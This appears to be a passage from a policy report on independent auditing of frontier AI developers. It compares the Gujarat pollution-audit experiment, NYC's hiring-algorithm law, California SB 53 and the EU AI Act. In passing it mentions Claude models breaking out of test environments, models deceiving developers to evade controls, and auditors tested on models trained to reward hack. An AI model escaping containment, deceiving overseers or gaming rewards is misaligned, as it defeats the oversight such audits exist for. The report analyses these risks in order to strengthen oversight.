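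Developers can do some of this checking cheaply themselves. *SoK* (2026), a study of security certification under an international standard called Common Criteria, advises manufacturers to run the laboratory's published tests before the laboratory does. This exposes outdated statements, claims copied from a specification sheet, and advertised features that customers must switch off to follow the product's security instructions. The study also advises giving a new unit and the draft instructions to someone who neither built the product nor wrote the documents, and treating every point where that person gets stuck as a fault.

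An AI developer could check a chatbot's system card against the chatbot itself whenever it updates the product. An employee from another team would set up the chatbot as a customer would, then test each claim in the card that a user can check. This could reveal that a filter described in the card was no longer running, but it would not uncover a hazard that nobody had thought of.

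## Who does the checking, and what a false statement costs

A reviewer can have full access to a model and still write a lenient report if the company that built it chooses the reviewer, pays the fee or decides whether to invite the reviewer back. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, writes that developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. This freedom is useful to a company that wants to learn about its model, but it could also be used to keep assessors away from awkward subjects and get a flattering report.

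### Evaluators' ties to developers

In September 2026 more than 100 people signed an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), says that companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that evaluators should not accept any reward that depends on their findings. It also says that companies should admit several evaluators and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

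These conditions exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that even the forum's more detailed guidelines are less strict than those of scientific journals. Their checklist covers current employment by the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. During METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures of the talks, which the checklist did not require.

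An evaluator can also have ties to a competitor. OpenAI announced in November that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, the guidelines require Goodfire to disclose it but do not bar Goodfire from serving as an assessor.

Bak-Coleman does not show that any of these ties changed a finding, and METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports in detail. But readers cannot tell what an evaluator left out for fear of losing access. An earlier article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), reports that many of the forum's members have also grown with money from the same circle of charities. Disclosure warns readers about a conflict of interest, but removing the conflict requires changing who chooses and pays the checker.

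### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Economists tested that change in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. The rules included safeguards: auditors needed certification, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

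Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly $800, so some auditors were presumably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. They made four changes:

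- A random draw assigned each plant its auditor, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors received about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

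The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat some measurements at these plants too, to compare the two systems.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed a plant within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
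| Particle readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for particles in the air. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met this limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Auditors had apparently invented readings low enough to pass without looking suspiciously good. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

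Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the reform changed how firms behaved rather than only attracting honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The size of this effect is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

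The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

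The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people who repeated the measurements might have started to collude with the auditors.

### What AI audits could copy

A public agency could keep a list of qualified AI auditors, assign one at random to each developer, and pay the auditor a flat fee from a levy on the industry. The assignment might last several years, because an AI auditor needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when clients are complicated, as in financial auditing.

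The agency should also watch for fees that are too low to pay for the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited AI audit costs at least $300,000, so an auditor paid $50,000 may sign off after little checking.

Repeat measurements would be easy to adapt. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the auditor's tests and compare the results. The developer would have to preserve the exact model, instructions and tools that the first team tested, because otherwise an update might cause any difference in the results.

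Paying for accuracy would be harder, because an auditor's report on a polluted river can be checked against the true pollution level, but most AI hazards have no such measure. The agency could instead ask auditors to examine several models, including one it had trained to misbehave, and pay them more if they found the fault. Anthropic did something similar when it ran a hacking exercise on a model it had trained to reward hack. Auditors who cannot find planted faults should not be auditing, though those who can may still miss an unfamiliar kind.

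Copying only one feature might achieve little. If developers still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency will help an auditor win work, even when someone repeats a few tests. If the agency assigns auditors at random but does not check their work, auditors can skip the tests and keep the fee. If developers face no penalty for a bad report, more accurate audits may leave their systems as hazardous as before.

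### When a false statement pays

Auditors and developers who consider misreporting face the same basic calculation. Leaving conscience aside, a false statement pays if

G > q × L

Here G is the gain from the statement, q is the chance that someone exposes it, and L is the loss after exposure, including fines, lawsuits and lost customers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer cuts its safety tests short but reports that it completed them. This lets it release a model two weeks early and gain $10 million. Exposure would cost it $40 million, so lying is profitable on average unless the chance of exposure is at least 25%.

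Now suppose that journalists have a 5% chance of discovering the truth. A regulator compares a random one in five statements with the raw test records, and always notices a false one. Employees have a 10% chance of reporting it, and an incident after release has a 10% chance of exposing it. If these possibilities are independent, the chance that the lie stays hidden is the product of the chances that each fails to expose it:

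0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.62

| Ways the truth could come out | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Does the lie pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists only | 5% | $2.0 million | Yes |
| Also random checks | 24% | $9.6 million | Yes, barely |
| Also whistleblowers | 32% | $12.6 million | No |
| Also incident reports | 38% | $15.4 million | No |

The regulator contributes most in this example, although it leaves 80% of statements unchecked. Random checks work only if the developer cannot predict which statements the regulator will choose and cannot alter the records afterwards.

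The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of exposure. A single fine under California's SB 53 is at most $1 million, so it would not deter a developer with $10 million to gain from a false statement, even if exposure were certain. To be deterred, the developer would have to fear fines for several violations at once, or the reaction of customers and courts.

Penalties for lying cannot correct a developer's honest mistake about whether its system is safe. But the developer knows how many tests it ran, which results it left out and whether anyone read the logs, so the law can do more by requiring specific statements about this work than by requiring a general assurance of safety.

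### Employees and incidents as sources

Employees may know about a false statement long before an auditor arrives, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it. SB 53 protects safety staff from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and to update them monthly on the investigation.

Limiting the protection to safety staff is a weakness, because an engineer in another department might be the only person to notice that the company had deleted failed tests. It is also unclear whether the protection would extend to a supplier's employees, such as those at the company that provided Anthropic's faulty test environments.

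SB 53 also makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports could help officials check earlier claims. For example, if a developer had written that its model could not escape a test environment, a report of an escape would give the state a reason to ask what evidence the developer had for that claim.

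However, the law defines incidents narrowly. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in a test meant to provoke such deception. The break-ins by Claude models injured nobody, so they would probably not count unless a model had also deceived Anthropic. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on the law, says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

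When developers have no legal duty to report incidents, officials have to ask about them. After Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins, Rep. Casar's office sent a follow-up letter asking which events the company had disclosed to governments or the affected organisations, whether anyone had warned it beforehand, and whether it could confirm that there had been no other incidents. There had been a fourth, which Anthropic discovered in August.

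### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has tried compulsory audits of automated systems. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum.

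For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used such software. Employers also decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to apply, and outsiders cannot see how they decide. The researchers use the term "null compliance" when nobody outside a company can tell whether it has complied.

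A later search found more audits, but they still covered few large employers. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.

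The published audits were also incomplete. Gerchick and colleagues found that most did not suggest a violation of the 0.8 rule, but that missing information about applicants could often change this. Suppose the example above left out 40 women who had not stated their sex, and the software had selected 10 of them. Including them would lower the selection rate for women to 50/140, or about 36%, and their impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.71.

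Employers with poor results had good reason not to publish them. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more. *Null Compliance* points out that this encourages employers to avoid the audit altogether, so no one learns of the problem, including them.

The chance of a fine was also small. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible city agency found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied largely on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test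 calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

If the agency catches one violation in 17 and imposes the maximum fine for a full year, the expected fine is about $32,000. This estimate is too high, since the agency examined only employers that had published an audit. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their software where appropriate.

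The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits as the agency and found more problems. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A more careful review would therefore have caught some violations, but it could not have revealed which employers had wrongly decided the law did not apply to them.

### Who can check frontier developers now

A mixture of laws and voluntary promises governs the companies that build the most capable models. The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

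| Rule | Who checks | Access | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No routine auditor; the attorney general enforces the law | Published documents, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Information on request; the model, including its source code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
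| White House accord | An outside auditor hired by each company | The dated commitments do not specify any | None |

The EU's penalty covers misleading information and refusal to give access, among other violations. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $300 million. In the earlier example, a fine of that size would make a lie worth $10 million unprofitable once the chance of exposure reached about 3.3%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the AI Office's enforcement powers over these models are only a few months old.

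Three American states have begun to require outside audits or prepare for them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition advised lawmakers on some of the bills and supports them.

- Illinois requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Its law, SB 315, also sets rules for the auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results.
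- California has passed two further laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits.
- Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing auditors. Lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027.

Congress is considering a national version, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would license outside organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praises the bill for creating a market in oversight. But Gujarat also had a market of certified auditors, and it rewarded those who reported what their customers wanted. A licensing law should therefore settle who chooses and pays the auditor, as well as who is qualified.

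The White House accord has the nearest deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each must form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire an auditor on time and still learn nothing from the audit for a year.

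A separate White House process for reviewing models before release is also voluntary, and only the participating companies know its terms, according to the AI Now Institute. Outsiders therefore cannot judge what it means for a model to have gone through the review.

Companies can also turn down a voluntary check. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. That same month, its chief executive proposed wider access for outside evaluators.

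In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. According to the article's summary on Just Security, more work is needed to make the evaluation of frontier AI viable, effective and transparent. The Gujarat experiment supports Aswad's concern. Anthropic's offer deals with what evaluators can see, but the experiment also changed who selected the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, all of which a developer cannot credibly arrange for itself.

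### Objections to compulsory audits

Audit fees are a small burden for the companies that most of these laws target. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold. Delay may cost much more, but regulators could reduce it by keeping auditors at the company all year rather than calling them in before each release. Audits may also bring in business. Brundage and colleagues argue that doubts about whether AI is trustworthy can discourage people from using it where it would help.

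Companies also worry that auditors will leak secrets or the model itself. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running tests on hardware that keeps the model's parameters hidden and releases only the measurements an evaluator needs. This could protect the model from theft, but it would not stop an auditor from repeating what an employee said in an interview. Auditors would still need to sign confidentiality agreements with penalties for breaking them.

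The shortage of qualified auditors may be the most serious practical problem, and strict independence rules make it worse because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or may do so soon. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its 13 authors has since joined Anthropic, another the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers OpenAI. A rule that excluded everyone with a recent tie might leave too few people to do the work.

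Bak-Coleman describes a compromise from medicine, in which two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a relevant company discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI audit team could likewise consult a former OpenAI engineer about how the company's systems work and have others write the conclusions.

A government could also hire the auditors itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, public assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. They would need enough staff to finish on time. The institute was commenting on a proposed American framework under which a federal agency would test models before release, but developers could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. An agency too understaffed to meet its deadlines could not prevent a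 release. Public assessors may also face political pressure, which is a reason to publish their methods and have a second team repeat some of their tests.

The last worry is false reassurance. When New York's law took effect, some news reports said it required companies to prove that their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias. The audits could not prove this, and a company could comply while publishing a poor result. Similarly, if outside evaluators test an AI model for a few weeks and find nothing, its developer may present that as proof of safety without having made a convincing case of its own.

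Auditors can reduce this danger by stating the limits of their access and reporting how many planted faults they found. A customer who reads that the auditors missed three of ten planted faults will be less impressed when they find no faults in the real system.
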